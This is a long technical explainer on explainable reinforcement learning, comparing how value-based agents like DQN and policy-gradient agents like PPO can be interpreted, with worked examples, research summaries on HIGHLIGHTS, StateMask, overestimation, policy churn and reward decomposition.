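# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents: policy-gradient policies compared with value-based ones

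## How the two kinds of agent choose an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train Atari and Go players, robot controllers, and the language models behind chatbots. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, a mathematical function with anywhere from thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Reading the weights does not reveal why the network picked one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published no later than 2024.

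The reasons for explaining reinforcement-learning agents are mostly practical. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists healthcare, autonomous driving and financial risk assessment as areas where opaque decision-making makes an agent unsuitable. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller example, in which a navigation agent sends a driver on an odd detour to avoid a traffic jam but gives no reason, so the driver can't tell whether the detour is good advice or a fault.

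A value-based agent estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient agent's network turns the situation directly into a probability for each action, without estimating rewards when the agent acts. People often claim that this makes policy-gradient agents harder to explain, because a list of expected rewards looks like a set of reasons, unlike a list of probabilities.

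### States, returns and values

At each time step the agent receives a state s, which describes its situation (for example, the pixels of a game screen or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints), and picks an action a. The environment returns a numerical reward r and a new state. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action for each state, and stochastic if it gives a probability π(a|s) for every action and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

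The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) used 0.99 for its Atari agents, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

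Three further quantities recur throughout the literature. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, which makes it the average of the action values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action. The advantage is the difference between them:

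A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. A Q-value assumes that the agent follows its policy after the action, which matters when someone reads the value as an explanation. The gap between two Q-values is the difference in expected return from changing only that one action. It doesn't show what return a different strategy would have produced.

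### Learning the values, or learning the choice

Q-learning is the standard value-based method. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action, and corrects it after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate is 9, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 10. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. The current estimate is 1.9 below the target, so with α at 0.1 it rises to 9.19. After many corrections, the estimates approach the true values of the best possible policy, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate.

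A table of estimates is impractical when the states are images, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. During training, the agent must also try actions that look inferior to find out whether it has underrated them. It usually does this by taking a random action with some small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

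Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Write θ for the weights of the network and J for the expected return. The direction in which to change the weights is

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) A(s,a) ]

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would make action a more probable in state s. Multiplying it by the advantage makes actions that did better than average more likely and actions that did worse less likely. E is the average over the states and actions that the agent meets while following its own policy. The oldest version, REINFORCE, uses the return the agent collected instead of the advantage. This gives the right direction on average, but returns vary so much between attempts that learning is slow and erratic.

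Actor-critic training makes policy-gradient updates less noisy. The policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates V(s). After a stretch of play, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate for the final state, then subtracts the critic's estimate for the starting state. The result is an estimate of the advantage. If it is positive, the agent did better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm makes the agent's recent actions more probable and raises the critic's estimate for the starting state. After training, the agent needs only the actor to choose actions.

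The best-known descendant of this scheme is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed at OpenAI. Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps, a critic supplies the advantage estimates, and the algorithm then makes several passes over the same batch of experience before it collects more. Repeated passes can wreck a policy by changing it too far on stale data. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

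min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where ε (unrelated to the exploration rate above) is typically 0.2. If an action had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 as the score of a random policy and 1 as the best result, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping −0.39. Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the policy does not settle on one action too early.

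### One choice among three actions

A small robot at a junction in a maze can go left, go right or wait. A Q-learner and a policy network have both learned the task, and both give going left the highest score. The policy network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. It then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

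| Action | Q-value | Cost of taking it instead of "left" | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Right | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Wait | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.045 |

Suppose a technician wants to close the left-hand corridor and asks how much the robot loses by doing something else. The Q-value for going right is half a point lower than the one for going left, and the Q-value for waiting is eight points lower. The technician can't work out these differences from the policy network's outputs, which are equal for going right and waiting and would be the same whether both alternatives were nearly as good as going left or both were disastrous.

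The logits are no more informative than the probabilities. Adding 100 to each gives 104, 101 and 101, but the probabilities stay at 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 because every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits have no units, and only the differences between them matter, because they set how likely one action is relative to another. A gap of 3 makes going left about twenty times as likely as waiting. Adding 100 to each Q-value also leaves the robot's choice unchanged, but it makes the predictions false, since the robot will not collect 110 points. Q-values are in units of reward, and anyone can check them by letting the agent play.

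A Q-learner reveals more about its choice of action than a policy-gradient agent does, but its Q-values can still explain little. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) reports that agents that had learned to destroy a swarm of aliens had average Q-values between 6.85 and 7.15 for all their actions, a spread it calls "meaningless" as an explanation of behaviour. Converting the values into estimated probabilities of success gave figures from 0.678 to 0.688, which are easier to understand but just as close together. The actions may well be nearly equal in value, since one keypress seldom decides a game, but such similar values don't show an observer why the agent chose one key over another.

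A Q-value also compresses an entire future into one number. A value of 10 could stand for one large reward soon or many small ones over time. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that when several policies are equally good, it is impossible to work out from the values alone which future the agent is heading for. In the paper's example, a state has two actions, one leading up and one leading down, with ties broken arbitrarily, and the value of the starting state is consistent with either path. Q-values can therefore show how much worse waiting would be, but they cannot in general show what would happen if the robot waited.

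### Why a logit is not a value

One might expect a well-trained policy to end up with logits that mirror the values anyway, with good alternatives scoring above bad ones. The training rule does not require it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the simplest case, a tabular softmax policy, which stores one separate logit for each state and action. There the gradient on a logit is proportional to

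π(a|s) A(s,a)

with a further factor for how often the agent visits the state. The probability of the action multiplies everything, so an action that the policy has almost abandoned hardly moves, however good or bad it is.

The robot's junction, for example, can be treated as a one-step choice in which going left, going right and waiting have true values of 10, 9.5 and 2. Under the probabilities in the table, the state value is about 9.62, so the advantages are 0.38, −0.12 and −7.62. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives pushes of +0.350, −0.005 and −0.345 on the three logits. The pushes on going right and waiting still differ greatly, so the tie between their logits would soon break. If going left reached a probability of 0.999, with the rest split evenly, the push on waiting would shrink to −0.004, less than an eightieth of what it was, and the logits would then change very slowly.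 The update rule does not move the gap between the logits for "right" and "wait" towards 7.5, the gap between their values. The logits depend on where they started and on when training stopped.

The action probabilities can even stay in the wrong order for a long time. Mei and colleagues trained a policy on a three-action problem with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, using exact gradients to avoid sampling noise. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the best action within 100 iterations. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first moved towards the action worth 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away. At this second start, the action worth 0.9 has a slightly smaller advantage than the best action but five times the probability, so under the formula it receives more than four times the push. The paper also proves that such a policy, trained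 on exact gradients, eventually reaches the optimum, but a person inspecting this one after 3,000 iterations would have found it giving most of its probability to an inferior action.

In practice, training uses sampled actions rather than the exact gradient. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that a single sampled update changes the chosen action's logit in proportion to (1 − π(a|s)) A(s,a), where the factor 1 − π(a|s) is largest for improbable actions. The robot waits about once in 22 visits to the junction. When it does, the logit for waiting drops some 200 times as far as the logit for going left rises after an ordinary visit. Updates from neglected actions are therefore rare but large, and averaging them over all visits gives the exact gradient's π(a|s) A(s,a) again. A policy still stops learning about an action once it stops trying it. In a neural network,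 however, many states share the same weights, so an update made in one state can shift the logits in another.

Q-learners have a milder form of the same problem, because they too correct an action's estimate only after trying it. However, random exploration keeps the agent trying every action at some minimum rate, and the size of each correction depends on the error in the estimate, not on how often the agent currently chooses the action. The Q-learning agents of Mnih and colleagues ended with exploration rates of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. At 0.01, an agent gathers little evidence about the actions it rarely chooses, so their Q-values deserve less trust than the Q-value of its usual action.

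An entropy bonus in the objective can restore the link between logits and values. Mei and colleagues show that in a one-step problem with a bonus of strength τ, the best policy is softmax(r/τ), so each logit equals the action's reward divided by τ, plus a constant. With τ at 1, the robot would go left with probability 0.62, right with probability 0.38 and wait about twice in ten thousand visits, and the differences between the logarithms of those probabilities would give the differences in reward. For longer tasks, a similar formula holds with a modified action value that counts future entropy as reward, and one method for copying agents into decision trees relies on recovering values from log-probabilities in this way. But this works only if training has converged and the reader knows τ. Schulman and colleagues used no entropy bonus when they ran PPO on the robot tasks.

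### Actions without a list

A robot arm sets the force on each joint, and each force can take any value in a range. In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs the parameters of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve. In the continuous-control agents of Mnih and colleagues, the network produced a mean for each component of the action and one variance shared by all of them. A DQN cannot do this because it needs one output per action, and there are infinitely many actions. Large discrete action sets are also a problem for a DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, notes that one Q-value per action may require a lot of computation, and that a language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) are already a policy.

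More of the information useful for explanation is lost here than in the three-action case. The mean shows what the agent is inclined to do and the spread shows how much its actions vary, but there is no list of rejected alternatives to ask about. A bell curve is also symmetric, so a steering policy centred on straight ahead assigns the same density to ten degrees left and ten degrees right, even when a wall stands on the left. The densities are equal because of the choice of curve, and their equality gives no information about the actions' values. The spread is an imperfect measure of confidence because an entropy bonus widens it.

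Some continuous methods still provide action values. In deterministic policy gradients, which Qing and colleagues describe, the policy outputs a single action, and the critic is a network that estimates Q from a state and an action. Training shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q estimates. Anyone who still has the critic can use it to estimate the value of any alternative action.

### Two claims in one

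The claim that policy-gradient agents are harder to explain than value-based ones can mean two things, which need different evidence. It can mean that a policy-gradient agent outputs less information that a person can read, or that it is harder to find out what its network computes to produce the output.

The claim about outputs is correct for the agents described so far, as the robot at the junction shows, but it is narrower than it sounds. An actor-critic agent also estimates V(s), which is about 9.6 at the junction, but this single number does not rank the actions. With a simulator, one can estimate a Q-value for each action by trying it and adding the reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. The actor never uses these Q-values when it acts, so they provide a separate assessment of its choice and may differ from whatever produced it.

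The design of the agents does not support the claim about the inside of the network. Mnih and colleagues trained Q-learners and actor-critic agents on Atari with the same hidden layers: 16 image filters, then 32 more, then 256 fully connected units. The Q-learner had one output per action, while the actor-critic agent had a set of action probabilities and one state value. The layers before these outputs were equally hard to read. The surveys by Qing and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues also attribute the black-box problem to deep neural networks in general, without singling out either family.

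Even if their layers are identical, the two kinds of network could learn different things in training. A Q-network has to estimate how much reward each action brings, while a policy network needs only enough information to pick a good action, which is often much easier. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether this makes the policy network harder or easier to interpret.

In neuroscience, some researchers doubt that brains store action values and have proposed policy-gradient algorithms as "value-free" models of how animals learn. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that policy-gradient agents can act without values but still need them to learn, because the update has to measure how successful an action was, and that measure is its value. Even REINFORCE, which has no critic, multiplies each update by the observed return, which is a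 one-sample estimate of Q(s,a). Using the immediate reward instead generally leads to a worse policy, except in single-step problems, where reward and value coincide. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of such problems in laboratory experiments has misled people. They call a policy-gradient agent's values "volatile" because the agent discards them after use. A Q-learner instead stores its values and derives its policy afresh whenever it acts. On this view, both families consist of an actor and a critic, and differ in which of the two they store.

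The argument that values shape a policy during training is persuasive, and it also holds for methods that train language models without a critic. It is less useful to someone who has only the finished agent, because values that were used in training and then discarded cannot explain the agent's current actions. The argument does give a reason to keep the critic after training, and a reason to suspect that a policy network might retain some trace of the values that shaped it. Only examining the network can show whether it does.

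### What counts as an explanation

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of explanation for these agents, as Qing and colleagues complain, but they commonly distinguish post-hoc explanations from policies that are readable by design. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the agent is trained and leaves the agent unchanged. A readable policy can be a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Only the part that chooses actions has to be readable. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train a tree as the actor but leave the critic as a neural network because it only assists the training.

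Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot went left at this junction. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance that the robot heads for the nearest exit unless its battery is low. The Q-values in the table give a local explanation, and a person could study thousands of such lists without noticing the rule about the battery.

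Saulières separates methods that depend on a particular type of policy from methods that treat the agent as a black box and work from its observed behaviour. A method that needs only states and the actions taken in them applies equally to a Q-learner and a policy network, even though the policy network outputs less information.

Faithfulness, also known as fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produces the agent's behaviour. A clear and plausible explanation can still be wrong. In the usual test, described by Cheng and colleagues, researchers remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They then remove the ones marked as unimportant and check that performance changes little. The test is useful but imprecise, since performance may also fall because a screen with a patch missing is unlike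 anything the agent met in training.

By this standard, a Q-learner's values faithfully explain the final step, because the agent chooses its action by comparing 10 with 9.5 and 2. But how the network computed the 10 is as obscure as how a policy network computed its 4.

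## A deep Q-network that plays Atari games

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known value-based agent, in 2015. The same program, with the same settings, learned dozens of Atari 2600 games from screen pixels and reached human level on many of them. Researchers have since studied both the action values DQN outputs and the layer that produces them, so DQN is a good case for checking how much those values explain.

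*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a network that receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Three layers of image filters and a layer of 512 fully connected units process them, and a final layer outputs the Q-values. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions a second at 60 frames per second. Training on one game takes 200 million frames, or about a week on one graphics processor.

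Two additions make the learning more stable. The agent stores a million steps of past play and trains on random samples of them. A second copy of the network, the target network, estimates the next state's value in the Q-learning update. This copy stays fixed for 10,000 steps at a time, and then the current weights overwrite it.

An observer can pause the game at any frame and compare the Q-values for firing and moving left, as at the robot's junction, or check whether the highest value has risen over the past second. But the Q-values predict rewards that training has clipped to between −1 and 1, so a prize of 100 points counts no more than a prize of 1. With γ at 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward half a minute away also counts for only about 1 per cent of an immediate one.

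### Mapping the last hidden layer

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied the 512 units that feed the final layer, which outputs the Q-values. They trained networks on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and for each game they recorded the activation of every unit in 120,000 game states. This made each state a point in 512 dimensions. They compressed the data to 50 dimensions, then used t-SNE to place the points on a two-dimensional map. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours close, so a cluster on the map is a set of game states that the last hidden layer represents in similar ways. The distances between far-apart clusters mean little.

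The clusters have no labels. The researchers wrote code to extract features from each game, such as the position of the ball or the submarine's oxygen level, and coloured the points by these features. They clicked on points to see the corresponding frames, and traced the order in which play moved between clusters.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Play began in a group of clusters where the agent dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and stayed there until the tunnel was finished. It then moved to clusters where the ball bounced around above the bricks, which scores quickly at little risk. One cluster held frames in which an emulator bug had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these frames the same high values as frames with finished tunnels, which suggests that its grouping depends on what tends to happen next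 as well as on how the screen looks. The map also showed a weakness when few bricks were left, as the ball often repeated one path without hitting anything.

The Seaquest agent steers a submarine and must shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. Its value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when a diver was within reach or on board. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen, never carried more than two divers (the bonus requires six) and sometimes shot at divers. It scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. Here the value estimates helped explain the behaviour, because they showed that the network had not learned to connect divers with reward. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the delay between picking up divers and receiving the reward, and to the clipping of the bonus.

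In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order and tended to hide from the ghosts in the top-left corner. It assigned lower values to frames that showed a 100-point bonus box than to other frames, which the paper also attributes to clipping.

Reading such maps by hand is slow, so the paper also builds a simplified decision process automatically. It calls this a semi aggregated Markov decision process, or SAMDP, and constructs it in four steps:

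1. Describe each game state by three numbers: its two map coordinates and the network's value estimate.
2. Group the states into 15 to 25 clusters. The usual k-means algorithm assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. The modified version also takes into account the moments just before and after it in the same game, so that a cluster tends to contain unbroken stretches of play.
3. Treat each passage from one cluster to another as a skill. From the recorded games, work out how long it takes, how much reward it brings and how often the agent chooses it.
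4. Repeat with different settings and keep a version that does well on four measures. These reward tight clusters, few passages between clusters, predictable passages, and values close to the network's own.

The result is a diagram of about twenty average screens joined by arrows. For Breakout, it recovered most of the structure that the researchers had found by hand. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters did better, but this is a weak test that grouping the raw screens by similarity might also have passed. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), a workshop paper on the same method, shows that one Breakout cluster has a single main exit and a clear role, digging the tunnel, while others have many exits and a blurred average screen that is hard to interpret.

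Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether they could use the diagram to detect a game that was going badly. They estimated one set of passage probabilities from the best runs and another from the worst, and flagged a new run once its moves fitted the second set better. The runs they did not flag scored 36 per cent above the average of all test runs in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman. They propose this as an "eject button" for handing control to a person, but nobody took over in the test, so the figures show only that the diagram can identify weak runs.

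The paper's boldest conclusion, that the network learns an internal model of the game, goes further than its evidence supports. The arrows come from recorded play, so they describe the agent and the game together and would exist even if the network represented nothing about the future. The activations determine only how the states are grouped. Some grouping by value is also inevitable, because the Q-values are computed from the last hidden layer in a single linear step, so states with nearly identical activations must have nearly identical values. The researchers also did not change any activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

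This method barely uses the Q-values, so researchers can also apply it to a policy network, by recording and mapping that network's last hidden layer in the same way. The SAMDP takes a value estimate as one of its three inputs, but an actor-critic agent's estimate of V(s) could serve as that input.

### Summaries built from action values

Nobody can watch thousands of hours of play, so an observer has to choose which moments to look at. Action values offer a simple criterion. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

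I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. At the robot's junction, with values of 10, 9.5 and 2, the importance is 8. In a corridor where every action is worth about 10, it is close to 0. The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 consecutive states so that a viewer can see what led up to it and what followed.

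Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents used Q-learning, but each computed its Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features rather than with a deep network. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose which agent should play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent took more risks early on.

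HIGHLIGHTS can fill a summary with five nearly identical moments. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. In both experiments, people's confidence was poorly related to their accuracy.

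The experiments show that good clips help people judge which agent plays better, but not that viewers understood why an agent chose its actions. Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses in the formula. First, it depends on the worst action, even if no sensible agent would consider it. A car on a bridge can always swerve over the edge, so every second on the bridge would count as important. Second, the importance comes from the agent's own estimates, so an agent that has not learned to recognise a danger will leave it out of its summary.

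*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines such summaries with Q-values split by type of reward. It avoids the first weakness by calculating a state's importance as the highest value minus the second-highest. That reduces the importance of the robot's junction from 8 to 0.5, because going right is almost as good as going left. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, still used the original HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for its user study.

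### Finding the critical moments without Q-values

A policy-gradient agent has no spread of Q-values to measure, but its action probabilities have a spread of their own. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions over all others. They measure this by the entropy of the probabilities,

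H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which is 0 when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if H falls below a chosen threshold.

Low entropy can make a state look critical even when the choice of action matters little. At the robot's junction, the probabilities are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which give an entropy of 0.37, against a maximum of 1.10 for three actions. The state therefore looks fairly critical, yet choosing right instead of left loses only half a point. Training concentrated the policy there, and ordinary training can make a policy nearly deterministic everywhere, so that every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore train with an entropy bonus, using soft actor-critic. A bonus of strength 1 would raise the entropy at the junction to 0.67, because the robot would go right more often.

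Even with the entropy bonus, Huang and colleagues found entropy a less reliable sign of critical states than action values. A policy can increase its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as a limit that cuts off extreme actions. Soft actor-critic also trains a critic that estimates Q(s,a), so they used a second definition, in which a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold.

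Their main user study used this second definition. Sixty people judged two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one, although their stated trust in the two did not differ significantly. The result supports showing people critical moments, but it is not evidence for finding those moments by entropy, because the study identified them using the critic of a policy-gradient policy.

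Other methods learn which time steps affect the final reward, without using the agent's outputs. EDGE, which Wenbo Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, fits a statistical model to recorded games to relate the steps of each game to its outcome. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that EDGE works poorly on long games and has to fit a new model for every game it explains.

StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Write η(π̄) for the original agent's expected total reward and η(π) for the reward of the agent with the mask in place. Training minimises

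|η(π) − η(π̄)|

while requiring the mask to intervene often enough, since otherwise it could succeed by doing nothing. The mask learns to randomise the steps that don't matter and leave the others alone. In Pong it interferes while the ball flies towards the opponent and stops when the ball approaches the agent's own paddle. The method needs only the ability to run the agent in a simulator and obtain its actions, so it works equally well on a Q-learner and a policy network. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most.

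To test the explanations, Cheng, Wu and colleagues made the agent act randomly during the steps each method ranked highest and measured how much the reward changed. StateMask produced the largest change in every game, with the clearest lead over EDGE in two long and complicated ones, StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. In a related test, they disrupted 10 per cent of the steps in Pong. The agent's winning rate fell by 85 percentage points when they used StateMask to choose the steps, 63 when they used EDGE, and 36 when they used the gap between the highest and the average Q-value.

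The paper suggests that the value-based methods did worse partly because value functions give similar numbers to neighbouring moments and so don't single out the decisive one. The comparison counts less against HIGHLIGHTS than it seems to, because neither of the two value-based rivals ranked states by the maximum minus the minimum Q-value. One used V(s) alone, which measures how good a situation is, not how much depends on the next action. The test also favours StateMask, because it measures the effect of random actions, which is what the mask trains on. In a survey of 41 people, 71 per cent preferred StateMask's choice of moments for a near-optimal agent and 59 per cent for a weaker one, but they were asked which explanation best matched their intuition, and an explanation can do that without being faithful.

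Other tools now use StateMask as a component. *RICE* (2024), for example, uses it to find the important steps when trying to improve agents whose training has stalled. StateMask gives each moment a score, but it doesn't show the value of the alternatives, which a Q-learner's outputs are meant to estimate.

### Whether the values are accurate

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions because its update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose three actions are all worth 10 and the network estimates 9, 10 and 11. The estimates are correct on average, but the update uses 11. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if m actions have equal true values, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.5 for three actions and about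 0.9 for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. Repeated updates spread this error to the estimates for earlier states.

The DQN's average value estimates exceeded the discounted rewards it actually collected in all 49 games tested, by amounts that varied widely. In Pong the excess was slight and the agent played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose far above the rewards it collected.

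Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to evaluate it:

r + γ Q_target(s′, argmax Q(s′,a′))

If one network overestimates an action's value by chance, the other is less likely to overestimate it too. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7, and the Asterix score rose from 70 to 180.

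The correction is only partial, since the target network is an older copy of the same network and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's own method trains two sets of Q-values and uses each to evaluate the actions chosen with the other. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and scored higher in 47. With entirely separate networks for the two sets, the estimates often became too low, and the gain in score over Double DQN shrank from 31 to 23 per cent. More accurate values therefore did not always come with better play, and whether the values are too high or too low depends on design details that an observer of the finished agent may not know.

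Whether this matters for an explanation depends on how evenly the error is spread. If all three values at the robot's junction are 3 points too high, they become 13, 12.5 and 5. The predicted return is wrong, but the order of the actions, the gaps between their values and the importance that HIGHLIGHTS computes are all correct. If only the value for going right is too high, by 1 point, it becomes 10.5 and overtakes the value for going left. Van Hasselt and colleagues expect errors in practice to differ between states and actions, and the improvement in play under Double DQN indicates that some of these errors had changed which action ranked first.

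Both papers compared predictions with the returns from the agent's own play and did not measure the ranking directly, so they reveal little about the actions the agent rejected. An observer who asks why the agent didn't move right relies on the less-tested predictions for those actions, but can check them in a simulator by forcing the rejected action.

The ranking itself is also unstable during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks one training update apart and counted the states in which the highest-valued action had changed. Each update used a small batch of experience (32 steps for Double DQN). The action changed in about 9 per cent of states per update for Double DQN, and 6 per cent for a larger agent called R2D2. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, that comes to around a million changes in each state on average.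 When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training, after the scores had levelled off, the rate was about 5 per cent per update.

The main cause appears to be that all states share the network's weights, so a noisy update for a few states shifts the values of all the others. Churn fell sharply when the researchers trained a linear function instead of a deep network. It also fell under a training method that widens the gap between the best and second-best actions, which suggests that many changes happen where two estimates are close. Churn doesn't ruin the scores because many choices in these games have no lasting effect. For example, moving left while falling changes nothing, and going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up.

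A finished agent no longer updates its weights, so its ranking of the actions in each state is fixed. But in some states the top action depends on when training stopped, and a copy saved one update earlier would rank a different action first. An observer can guard against this by comparing several copies of the network saved late in training and by treating a small gap between the top two values as a tie. A summary based on the highest value minus the lowest should be less sensitive to the stopping point, since it hardly changes when two nearly equal actions swap places at the top.

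Churn may not be limited to value-based agents. Schaul and colleagues report a preliminary result that hints at high churn in some actor-critic agents. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes churn in both value and policy networks, whose outputs change after each update even for states outside the training batch. The action probabilities that a policy network outputs can therefore also depend on when training stopped.

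## A strategy-game agent whose action values are split by type of reward

Even an accurate Q-value doesn't show why an action is good. A racing agent may give swerving a higher value because it brings the car closer to the finish or because it avoids a crash, and the number doesn't show which. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) proposed giving a separate value for each type of reward. Two of them were also in an Oregon State University group that tested the idea on people, using an agent that plays a small strategy game.

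### One value for each type of reward

Programmers often write a reward function as a sum of several terms. The reward for OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Standard training gives the agent only the total. Reward decomposition gives it each term R_c(s,a) separately, where c stands for the type of reward. An expected sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the action values split in the same way:

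Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Each component Q_c(s,a) is the expected discounted total of type-c reward after taking action a in state s. The agent still chooses the action with the highest sum of components.

Suppose the robot at the junction collects five types of reward, and its values for going left and right split as follows:

| Type of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the exit | 13 | 10 | +3 |
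| Collecting parcels | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Time taken | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Battery use | −4 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Collisions | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The two actions have almost the same total. The last column, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation (RDX), shows that going left earns more from the exit and the parcels but uses far more battery.

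An RDX with a dozen rows is hard to take in, so the paper also defines a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the decisive rows. For the robot, the calculation has three steps:

1. Add up everything that counts against going left: 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8.
2. Take the advantages of going left, largest first, until their sum exceeds 3.8. The exit alone gives 3, and adding the parcels gives 4. These two form the positive set, MSX+.
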